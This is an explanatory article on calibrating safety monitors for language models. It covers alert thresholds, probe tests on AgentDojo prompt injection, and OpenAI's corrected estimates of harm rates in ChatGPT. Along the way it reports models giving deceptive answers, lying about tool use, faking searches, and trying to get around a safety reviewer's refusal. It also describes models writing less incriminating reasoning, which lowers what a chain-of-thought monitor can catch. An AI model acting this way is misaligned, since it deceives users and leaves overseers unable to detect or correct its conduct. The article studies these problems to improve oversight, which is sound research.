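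For the mathematical test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved problems from the public MATH data set. A verifier for mathematical reasoning scored each step, and OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether the solution was correct. For harmful content, Llama Guard scored conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming, and a small model trained on the FineHarm data set scored single answers from that set. The table shows approximate results at a 20 percent false-alarm target, from *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

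| Test | CRC Monitor: detected | E-valuator: detected | CRC Monitor: average alert point | E-valuator: average alert point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic red-teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On MATH, the simple threshold detected about as many wrong solutions as e-valuator, and detected them earlier. In the red-teaming data, it missed two thirds of the harmful conversations, while e-valuator missed just under half. The CRC Monitor's earlier alerts in the red-teaming data are partly misleading, because each monitor's average covers only the conversations in which it raised an alert. Harm may appear late in the conversations that only e-valuator caught.

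Sadhuka and colleagues found that a simple threshold on the verifier's scores performed clearly worse than e-valuator. On a question-answering test with a 40 percent false-alarm target, the threshold caught 36 percent of failures, compared with 78 percent for e-valuator, and its false-alarm rate was only 12 percent. The verifier in that test was a language model that wrote its probabilities as text. If it often repeated the same round numbers, no threshold would have produced a false-alarm rate close to 40 percent. This can't fully explain the difference, because e-valuator also did better on MATH, where a specialised verifier produced numerical scores.

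The same study shows that the alert threshold needs calibrating even when the probabilities are already calibrated. Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated the verifier's probabilities of success and raised an alert whenever one fell below ε. The false-alarm rate still exceeded ε in some tests. Calibrated probabilities don't indicate how many successful answers will be given a probability below ε at some step.

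The near-perfect result on FineHarm is weak evidence of performance on harder cases. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built the data set from about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers, 44 percent of them harmful. Flagging every harmful prompt without reading the answer would catch 98.8 percent of harmful answers, with a false-alarm rate of 37.5 percent. Harmful words are also spread roughly evenly through the answers, so an early alert often detects harm that has already begun rather than predicting it. Li and colleagues' own monitor read an average of 18 percent of an answer's tokens and performed about as well as classifiers that read the whole answer.

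*PGuard* (2026) reports even earlier warnings from another monitor. Among the unsafe answers that monitor detected, 86.3 percent triggered an alert within the first tenth of the text. As with the red-teaming conversations, this figure excludes unsafe answers the monitor missed.

A false-alarm rate of 20 percent may be acceptable when a false alarm only means solving a mathematical problem again. If 10 of a million conversations are harmful, that rate produces about 200,000 false alarms. The CRC Monitor could then serve only as the first stage of a two-stage monitor, with a classifier that uses more compute reading a fifth of all traffic. Results at 20 percent also may not hold at lower false-alarm rates. Gao reports that in tests of a monitor called PrefixGuard on four sets of agent tasks, good ranking didn't ensure useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

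### Guaranteeing detection instead

An operator who worries more about misses can use the same rule to limit the share of unsafe answers that never trigger an alert. The operator then calibrates on unsafe answers and chooses the lowest threshold that meets the target, to limit false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues tried this on the mathematical problems. The miss rate was within its target, but strict targets led to many false alarms, especially for Claude.

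They know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a miss rate, and describe e-valuator as unable to do so. Sadhuka and colleagues disagree, noting that swapping the roles of successful and failed answers would let their method limit misses.

The hard part of either method is finding enough unsafe answers. Conformal risk control needs at least 9 of them to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10 percent, and at least 99 to guarantee a rate of at most 1 percent. If 10 in a million conversations are harmful, a random sample would need about 10 million conversations to supply 99, and the slow test would have to check them all. Red-teamers could produce 99 unsafe answers much sooner, but the guarantee would then apply only to harm that resembles what they produced.

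## Testing alarm thresholds on language-model agents

Developers usually report an activation probe's AUROC, but an operator needs an alert threshold to use it. Gao, of Alibaba Cloud, tested whether probes with a high AUROC also give usable alerts. In four settings, he chose thresholds from calibration data for false-alarm targets of 5 and 10 percent, then measured the results on test cases. To pass, a monitor had to reach a detection rate of 80 percent at both targets, and none did.

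### One task, many chances for a false alarm

Suppose a monitor scores every step of an agent's task, and each harmless step has a 5 percent chance of raising an alert. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

If an alarm has a 5 percent false-alarm rate at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per task is 22.6 percent for 5 steps, 40.1 percent for 10 and 64.2 percent for 20. To keep that chance at 5 percent over 10 steps, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent per step.

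Steps in the same task are rarely independent, so the false-alarm rate per step doesn't determine the rate per task. If each task has ten steps and the rate per step is 5 percent, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5 percent, if the same tasks cause false alarms at every step, to 50 percent, if no task causes more than one. Measuring the rate per step more precisely doesn't narrow this range.

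Gao points out that an agent may produce several answers, or make several attempts, for one user's task, and that the operator pays for reviews by the task. Alarms should therefore be decided once per task, using only the task's highest score, much as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* does for a single answer.

### Deriving a certified threshold

Suppose the calibration set holds m harmless units, drawn independently from the same population as the harmless units the monitor will score in use. The operator takes each unit's highest score and sorts these m scores from highest to lowest. The r-th score is the threshold, and the monitor raises an alert when a new unit's highest score exceeds it. The true false-alarm rate q is the share of all harmless units in the population whose highest score exceeds the threshold. The operator can't observe q, but can calculate how much it varies from one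 calibration set to another.

The rarity of a harmless unit is the share of all harmless units that score higher than it does. If there are no ties, 5 percent of harmless units have a rarity below 0.05, 10 percent have one below 0.10, and so on. The rarities in the calibration set are therefore m random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The r-th highest score has the r-th smallest rarity, which is q. So q follows the Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1, and its average is r/(m + 1).

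The upper bound follows from counting. The rate q is above some value u only if fewer than r of the m rarities are below u, and each one is below u with probability u. So

P(q > u) = Σ C(m, j) × uʲ × (1 − u)^(m − j), summed from j = 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. Setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for u gives the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 95 percent confidence. The operator uses the largest r whose bound is within the target.

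With 100 harmless units, the upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is 4.7 percent if the threshold is the second-highest score and 6.2 percent if it is the third-highest, so the second-highest is the lowest score that meets a 5 percent target. The bound is 8.9 percent for the fifth-highest score and 10.2 percent for the sixth-highest, so a 10 percent target allows the fifth-highest. The average true rate at that threshold is 5/101, or about 5 percent, which is well below the target because a confidence bound based on so few units needs a wide margin.

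If scores can tie, the bound still holds as long as the monitor raises no alert when a new score equals the threshold. Gao's original code did raise an alert in that case. He corrected it after the test, and the correction changed no decisions.

### Fifty-nine harmless units, or 2,995

The strictest threshold that the calibration data can supply is the highest score, with r = 1. The sum then has one term, and a target false-alarm rate α requires

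(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

By the rule of three, certifying a target rate α takes roughly 3/α harmless units. A 5 percent target requires at least 59 units, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1 percent and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8 percent. A 10 percent target requires 29, and a 0.1 percent target requires 2,995. In the earlier example with 10 harmful conversations in a million, certifying the rate at which half of the alerts are real would take about 333,000 harmless conversations, three times as many as conformal risk control requires for its average guarantee.

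If the operator has fewer units than this, no observed score qualifies as a threshold. The procedure then sets the threshold to infinity, and the false-alarm rate is zero only because the monitor never raises an alert. Sadhuka and colleagues designed e-valuator to handle this case in the same way, and they recommend choosing a target that the available data can support.

Gao doesn't claim that the certificate is new. Tong and colleagues published the same calculation, and the figure of 59 units, in 2016. A 10 percent target at 95 percent confidence needs 29 units and a 5 percent target at 90 percent confidence needs 45, but they swap these two figures.

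### Results in four settings

The four settings differ in what the monitor predicts, and only one of them concerns an unsafe action:

- *Models Under Pressure* is the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues. Each text is one unit, and the monitor predicts whether it is high-stakes.
- *LASR* contains requests to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The monitor predicts, before the answer starts, whether the model will refuse.
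- *AgentDojo* tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's instructions.
- *ST-WebAgentBench* gives an agent tasks in customer-management software. The monitor predicts whether the task will fail, and the unit is a task template with several variants.

The table shows Gao's results for activation probes. "Harmless" means the class that should not raise an alert, so in LASR it means requests that the model answers.

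| Setting | AUROC | Harmless calibration units | Target | Certified upper bound | False alarms on test | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.945 | 69 | 5% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| | | | 10% | 8.8% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| LASR | 0.934 | 372 | 5% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| | | | 10% | 9.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 100 | 5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
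| | | | 10% | 8.9% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average over tokens | 0.922 (single attempts) | 100 | 5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | | | 10% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | 23 | 5% | none | no threshold | no threshold |
| | | | 10% | none | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao also tested monitors that read only the visible text and monitors that combined this text with the activations. On Models Under Pressure, the combined monitor did best, catching 64 percent of high-stakes texts at the 5 percent setting, compared with 38 percent for the text monitor. On LASR, the combined monitor and the probe each caught 72 percent of refusals at that setting, and the text monitor caught 61 percent. Probes can therefore help at low false-alarm rates, even though they missed the pass mark.

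In the LASR test data, 207 of the 969 requests also appear in the training data. On the other 762, the probe's detection rates were only slightly lower, at 71 and 77 percent, so the overlap doesn't explain the result.

### AgentDojo: ten attempts at each case

The agent for AgentDojo was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It attempted each of 119 test cases ten times, with some randomness in its answers. The monitor read the activations just after the agent received the injected text and before its next action. Of the 1,190 attempts, 602 reached this point, across 82 cases. Counting only those attempts, 75 cases had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

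Gao treated all the attempts at a case as one unit. A false alarm is a case where any safe attempt raises an alert, and a detection is a case where any unsafe attempt does. The 31 cases with both safe and unsafe attempts can therefore count as a false alarm and a detection at once.

The main probe, which read the last token of the prompt, flagged 2 of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5 percent setting. A second probe, which averaged over all tokens, had an AUROC of 0.922 but flagged none. The exact 95 percent interval for 0 of 38 runs from 0 to about 9 percent, so the second probe's detection rate was very low even allowing for the small sample.

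However, Gao calculated the AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts and the detection rate of zero over cases, so he leaves the pair out of his chart. The main probe's AUROC measured by case was 0.803, which is much less surprising alongside a detection rate of 5 percent.

The mixed cases probably explain the gap. Suppose an agent obeys the attacker in nine of ten attempts at a case, and all ten get similar high scores because the agent had read nearly the same text. The one safe attempt barely affects the AUROC over single attempts, where it is a small part of the harmless class, but it adds a harmless unit with a very high score when results are counted by case. With 100 calibration units and a 5 percent target, two such cases are enough to push the threshold above most unsafe attempts.

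The number of attempts per case is a design choice that strongly affects the result. When Gao recalibrated the text monitor using only the first attempt at each case, it caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5 percent setting. With ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38. When he tested each of the ten attempts separately, only four had enough harmless calibration units for a 5 percent threshold. All ten had enough for a 10 percent threshold, but the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5 to 94 percent depending on the attempt. The ten-attempt results apply only to a system that retries tasks and doesn't stop at the first alert.

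### Too little calibration data

Gao separates three reasons why a probe with a good AUROC may not support a usable threshold. On ST-WebAgentBench, the reason was too little calibration data. The 23 harmless templates could not certify a false-alarm rate below 12.2 percent. Scoring more steps would not have helped, because steps from the same template are not independent. The test runs alone produced 2,237 scored steps but covered only 28 harmless templates.

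Whether 23 units are too few depends on the guarantee the operator wants. Conformal risk control needs only 19 for a 5 percent target, so it would have set a threshold at the highest of the 23 scores. The false-alarm rate, averaged over many calibration sets, would be at most 1/24, or 4.2 percent. But about 31 percent of those sets would give a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 5 percent.

A small calibration set also reduced detection on Models Under Pressure. With 69 calibration units, the threshold for the 5 percent false-alarm target had to be set at the highest calibration score. At that threshold, the probe caught 50 percent of high-stakes texts in the test, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At the 10 percent setting, it caught 65 percent, and the false-alarm rate was still only 2 percent. More calibration units would have justified a lower threshold for the 5 percent target,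 which would have caught some of the missed texts while staying within that target.

### Harmful and harmless scores that overlap

More calibration data can't help if the highest-scoring harmless units score as high as many harmful ones, because any threshold strict enough to exclude those harmless units also misses many harmful ones. AUROC can still be high in this case, because it averages over all harmless units, while a strict threshold depends only on the few that score highest.

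LASR shows how to tell whether a shortfall in detection comes from overlapping scores or from too little calibration data. Gao also tried thresholds without the safety margin that certification requires. At the 10 percent false-alarm target, removing the margin raised the probe's detection rate from 78 to 81 percent, just over the pass mark, but the false-alarm rate was 11.4 percent. The shortfall at this target therefore came partly from the limited calibration data. At the 5 percent target, removing the margin raised detection from 72 to 75 percent, still below the pass mark, so most of that shortfall came from overlapping scores.

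A developer can reduce the overlap by training the monitor for the range of false-alarm rates that the operator will use. Ordinary AUROC gives equal weight to every harmless case. *Partial AUROC* covers only part of the curve, such as false-alarm rates from 0 to 10 percent, so training on it concentrates on the harmless cases with the highest scores. When Gao tried this on LASR, the monitor did better at the certified 10 percent setting even though its ordinary AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. Detection rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent, and false alarms fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent.

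This single example, which Gao tried after seeing the test results, shows that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions, but not that training this way will usually help. In a version trained for the 5 percent range, detection fell from 71.9 to 57.4 percent.

### Test cases unlike the calibration cases

On AgentDojo, the 10 percent threshold had a certified bound of 8.9 percent on the false-alarm rate, but the main probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7 percent. The text and combined monitors each raised them on 15, or 20 percent. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, a threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 scores would have produced about 3.7 false alarms in 75 cases on average. The probability of 14 or more would have been 0.17 percent, even allowing for the threshold being too low by chance. Gao therefore concludes that the two sets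 of cases differed. They involved different user tasks, although the agent, code and type of attack were the same.

When the threshold moved from the second-highest to the fifth-highest calibration score, the main probe's false alarms rose from 0 to 14 and its detections from 2 to 20. Many safe and unsafe cases therefore scored within a narrow band, so a small shift in scores can greatly change both rates.

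The overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between kinds of task. At the 5 percent setting, the text monitor raised two false alarms in 75 cases, a rate of 2.7 percent. Both were in tasks involving the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3 percent. All the monitor's detections also came from Slack tasks.

A certificate is of little use if the probe has learned a feature that merely accompanies the harm in the calibration data. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe to detect instructions injected as banners in an agent's screenshots. It separated clean screenshots from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But when they replaced the banner's instructions with scrambled letters, they found no clear sign that the probe could tell this harmless banner from the attack. With only 20 test runs, they could not rule out a moderate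 ability to do so. In live use, a probe that mainly detects banners could raise false alarms on advertisements and cookie notices, even if the operator had certified a low false-alarm rate on clean screenshots.

In a larger experiment, thresholds worked better on new runs. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether an agent's run would fail. They set the alarm threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent on average, and tested it on four benchmarks with several settings for how far ahead the monitor looks. Average false-alarm rates were between 7 and 13 percent, and detection rates were between 51 and nearly 100 percent. On one benchmark, τ²-Bench, the false-alarm rate was above 10 percent at all six settings. Those settings shared the same runs, so this is closer to one unfavourable split of the data than to six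 separate failures, and a guarantee that holds only on average allows for such a split.

These results concern ordinary task failure, which is much more common than serious harm. Huang and colleagues also show that a detector can have a good detection rate but raise alerts too late to be useful. A simpler detector caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but on average only 4 to 8 percent of the run remained when it raised the alert.

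### Small samples and unmeasured costs

The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests are stronger evidence than the Models Under Pressure and LASR tests because Gao fixed the procedure before generating the results of the first two, but had seen earlier results on the others. However, AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, short of the minimum of 40 he had set, and both agent tests used the same 7-billion-parameter model with one choice of layer. AgentDojo covered one type of attack, and none of the four tests involved an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

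Gao is the only author, and the published files let others recalculate his results from the stored scores but not rerun the agents. The four settings show that a high AUROC can accompany an unusable threshold, but they do not show how often this happens, because they are not a random sample of monitoring tasks. Gao chose the 80 percent pass mark himself, and an operator with no better monitor may accept a detection rate of 72 percent.

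A suitable pass mark would depend on how much work it takes to review alerts and how interrupting the agent affects its results, and Gao measured neither. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of interruption, using a monitor that predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the monitor raised an alert, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions. On HotPotQA, a set of multi-step research questions, one model's success rate fell from 64 percent to 38.5 percent even with the most favourable intervention. Another model's results hardly changed with its most favourable intervention.

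The researchers explain this with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the monitored system turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

so intervention helps only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot of 50 household tasks in a simulated environment, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so intervention would help only if more than 82 percent of tasks failed. The actual figure was 89 percent, and in the full test of 202 tasks the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points. The estimate of d is rough, because very few tasks in the pilot succeeded without intervention.

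By the same calculation, the system can ruin fewer tasks when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of a million tasks would end in a harmful action, and the monitored system prevents 9 of them. If a ruined task were as bad as a harmful action, the system would do more damage than good once it ruined more than 9 harmless tasks. If a harmful action were 1,000 times as bad as a ruined task, the system could ruin up to 9,000 harmless tasks, or 0.9 percent of all tasks, before doing more damage than good.

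## OpenAI's estimates of harm rates in live use

A company can estimate how often its model causes harm by counting cases with an imperfect monitor and then correcting the total, provided it knows how often the monitor is wrong. OpenAI has published several such counts for ChatGPT since August 2025. Language models did most of the labelling, and the published human checks cover only small or specially selected sets of cases.

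### From flagged answers to a true rate

The first count, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), is of deceptive answers, which misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI used a monitor to check each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In a sample of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8 percent of answers from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1 percent from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model.

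Some of these flags are false alarms, and the monitor also misses some deception. Let a be the share of answers flagged, b the true rate of deception, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The flagged answers consist of detected deception and false alarms, so

a = b × d + (1 − b) × f.

Subtracting f from both sides gives a − f = b × (d − f), and therefore

b = (a − f) / (d − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

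OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81 percent and its detection rate at 84 percent, using an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. It did not publish the size of the set or the share that was deceptive. The correction requires the false-alarm rate, which can't be calculated from the precision and detection rate without that share. If 5 percent of the set was deceptive, the false-alarm rate was about 1.0 percent, and the corrected rates are 4.5 percent for o3 and 1.3 percent for GPT-5, a reduction by a factor of 3.5. If instead the precision of 81 percent also held in live traffic, the rates are about 4.6 and 2.0 percent, a reduction by a factor of 2.3.

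If half of the set was deceptive, the monitor's false-alarm rate on it was about 20 percent. The monitor can't have had that rate in live traffic, where it flagged only 2.1 percent of GPT-5's answers in total. So either less than about a tenth of the set was deceptive, or the set's harmless conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones. If they were harder to judge, the set is a poor guide to the monitor's errors in live use.

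### Small shares and false alarms

The correction becomes fragile when harm is rarer than false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 0.12 percent of conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and a detection rate of 90 percent. The estimated true rate is

(0.0012 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.00022, or 0.022 percent.

If the false-alarm rate is 0.12 percent, the estimated rate of harm is zero. If it is 0.08 percent, the estimate doubles to 0.044 percent. Errors in the detection rate matter less, because that rate would have to be 45 percent instead of 90 to double the estimate. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, the company would need about 400,000 reliably labeled harmless conversations. Even then, the estimated rate of harm would have a standard error of about a quarter of its own size.

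The shares OpenAI published in October 2025 are in this range. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three kinds of distress.

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

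These figures describe users and don't measure harm by the model, which may have answered most of them well. The two columns also measure different things. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Counting users instead of messages also raises the false-alarm rate. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 messages would wrongly count about 0.05 percent of users who send 50 messages a week. That would equal most of the 0.07 percent reported for psychosis or mania.

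The Decoder, a technology news site, multiplied OpenAI's shares by roughly 800 million weekly users. The 0.07 percent with possible signs of psychosis or mania came to 560,000 people. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected the shares for the monitor's errors. If 0.07 percent is the uncorrected share and the monitor detects 90 percent of cases, the corrected number is about 530,000 people with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent of users, and about 180,000 with a rate of 0.05 percent. If the monitor has no false alarms but detects only half of the cases, the corrected number is 1.1 million.

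OpenAI acknowledges the problem of false alarms in a footnote, comparing its monitor to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It calls the shares its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

Outside clinicians reviewed OpenAI's definitions and more than 1,800 model responses, but the published agreement figures cover only the responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether each response was desirable, and agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. Random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement if half of the responses were judged undesirable, so this is moderate agreement at best. These figures don't measure how accurately the monitor recognised users in distress.

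### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, give more detailed figures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A GPT-5 model labelled the last answer in each conversation, with separate instructions for each kind of misbehaviour.

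OpenAI also tried to forecast the rates before releasing a model. It took real conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates OpenAI measured later, per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
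|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had carried out a search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, such as how tools behave, rather than to changes in what users ask.

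Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They were closer to the measured rate in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they were closer in 8, so the method is more useful for warning of large changes than for estimating rates precisely. Improving the simulation did not help every category. Before the release, OpenAI forecast in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that 99.9534 percent of answers would comply with its harassment policy, which is 46.6 violations per 100,000. The measured rate was 63.4, and the revised forecast of 36.5 was further from it than the original.

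The measured rates are the shares of answers the grader flagged, without the correction for its errors. If the grader wrongly flags 3 harmless answers in 100,000, those errors barely affect the rate for sexual content but account for about four fifths of the rate for self-harm. Comparing forecasts with later measurements can't reveal such errors, because the researchers used the same grader for both. If the grader missed half of all harassment in both the simulation and live use, the two rates could still match perfectly.

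Harm rates also change while a model is deployed. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing system prompts during that time. A model's measured rate can therefore depend on when OpenAI measured it.

### Reviewing only the alerts

Reviewers who check the grader's work usually spend their time on the cases it flagged, which measures precision but not the detection rate. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 1,200 of a million conversations. Reviewers read all 1,200 and find that 200 are harmful, a precision of about 17 percent. They would see the same 1,200 conversations whether the detection rate was 90, 50 or 10 percent, but the monitor would have missed about 22 harmful conversations at 90 percent, 200 at 50 percent and 1,800 at 10 percent.

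Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. When people with a positive result on a quick test are more likely to get the trusted test, the quick test appears to catch more disease than it does. Reading a few unflagged cases does not fix this. Suppose the reviewers also read 1,000 random unflagged conversations and find no harm. All 200 harmful conversations they have found were flagged, so the detection rate appears to be 100 percent. But the 1,000 were drawn from about a million unflagged conversations, and by the rule of three, about 3,000 of those could be harmful. The detection rate could therefore be as low as 6 percent.

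OpenAI's monitoring of its own employees' coding agents has this weakness. The monitor rates misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). To estimate the detection rate, OpenAI labelled 21 real transcripts as severity 3 and ran the monitor ten times on each. The monitor rated them 3 or higher in 97.6 percent of runs. On another 63 transcripts that people considered borderline, the monitor did so in 69 percent of runs.

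The monitor was tested ten times on the same 21 transcripts, so the 210 results are not independent. Even if it had caught all 21 every time, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would extend down to about 84 percent. OpenAI also does not explain how it found the 21 transcripts. If earlier alerts led OpenAI to them, they would be the kind of case the monitor already detects.

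OpenAI also tested how the monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour by removing each known category from its instructions in turn. The monitor still rated 95 percent of severity 3 cases at least 2, but rated fewer than half of them 3. Most new kinds of serious misbehaviour would therefore score just below the level that people mainly review. OpenAI is developing further stages to pass on unusual cases rated 1 or 2.

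The search for new misbehaviour in ChatGPT also depends on an unmeasured detection rate. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 answers and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurs in more than about 1 answer in 35,000, assuming their automated search finds anything that appears at least ten times. A kind that common would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times only 0.5 percent of the time. They allow for up to ten new kinds, which brings the total risk of missing one to 5 percent. The statistics are sound, but the main evidence for the assumed detection rate is a test showing that the search would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and they already knew about it when they ran the test.

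### Sampling the cases without an alert

To measure the detection rate, a company has to review a random sample of unflagged conversations. Sampling them all with equal probability is inefficient, because most misses probably have scores just below the threshold. The company can sample conversations in that range more heavily if it records each conversation's chance of selection and weights each reviewed case by one divided by that chance, so a case selected with probability 1/2 counts as two. The weights correct for the uneven sampling, as they do in importance sampling.

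In the example with a million conversations, suppose the reviewers read all the flagged ones, half of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones, and 5,000 of the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful cases found | Weight | Estimated harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Unflagged, highest scores | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Other unflagged | 988,800 | 5,000 | 0 | 198 | 0 |

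The estimate is 220 harmful conversations, a rate of 0.022 percent. The monitor flagged 200 of them, so its estimated detection rate is 91 percent. Without the weights, the estimated detection rate would be 95 percent (200 out of 210). This method doesn't require knowing the false-alarm rate in advance, because the reviewers identify the false alarms.

If the high-scoring group contains 20 misses and the rest contains 2, the weighted sample's estimate of total misses has a standard error of about 20. Reviewing 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen with equal probability would give a standard error of about 47. Equal sampling would need about 50,000 reviews to match the weighted sample's accuracy.

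The main uncertainty is still how many harmful conversations the low-scoring group contains. Finding no harm in 5,000 of these conversations is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with up to about 590 misses among all 988,800. With 590 misses, the detection rate would be about 25 percent. To rule out as few as 22 misses, reviewers would have to read about 126,000 conversations without finding harm, which would take 10,500 hours at five minutes each.

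These weights also multiply reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly judge one harmless conversation in 1,000 to be harmful, the 5,000 low-scoring reviews will produce about five false findings. Each counts 198 times, so together they add almost 1,000 harmful conversations to the estimate. A judge's false alarms inflate the estimates from repeated sampling in the same way. A second reviewer could check every harmful finding with little extra work, because there are so few. But if clinicians disagree about a quarter of difficult responses, a second opinion won't settle every case.

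Williams and colleagues suggest that future forecasts use similar sampling, concentrating on conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the bias this introduces. They note that even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### When the model's reasoning reveals less

A detection rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 simulated coding tasks based on employees' use. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent) at severity 3 or higher, a reduction of 53 percent. If the two counts are independent, sampling error alone gives a range of about 30 to 69 percent for that reduction. OpenAI publishes four of Astra's flagged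 cases but does not report how many of the 107 flags a person confirmed. The monitor has assigned severity 4 only in false alarms or in artificial tests.

The comparison assumes the monitor works equally well on both models. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. The system card attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omits the evidence a monitor needs. In OpenAI's tests, monitors given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors given both reasoning and actions, as the live system is, generally did worse on Astra.

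If false alarms are negligible and the monitor catches 90 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour, catching only 42 percent of Astra's would produce the 53 percent drop in flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. Detection probably didn't fall that far, because Astra also behaved better in separate tests that looked at its actions. Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal in 5 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. Still, some of the drop could come from misses, and OpenAI would need to review unflagged cases from both models to find out how much. It could start with a random tenth of the roughly 7,400 Astra tasks rated 1 or 2 (13.6 percent of Astra's total), which would take about 740 reviews.

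In 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, Astra's chain of thought also showed signs that the model suspected a test, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check also relies on the chain of thought, so it can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

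### Private conversations and outside checks

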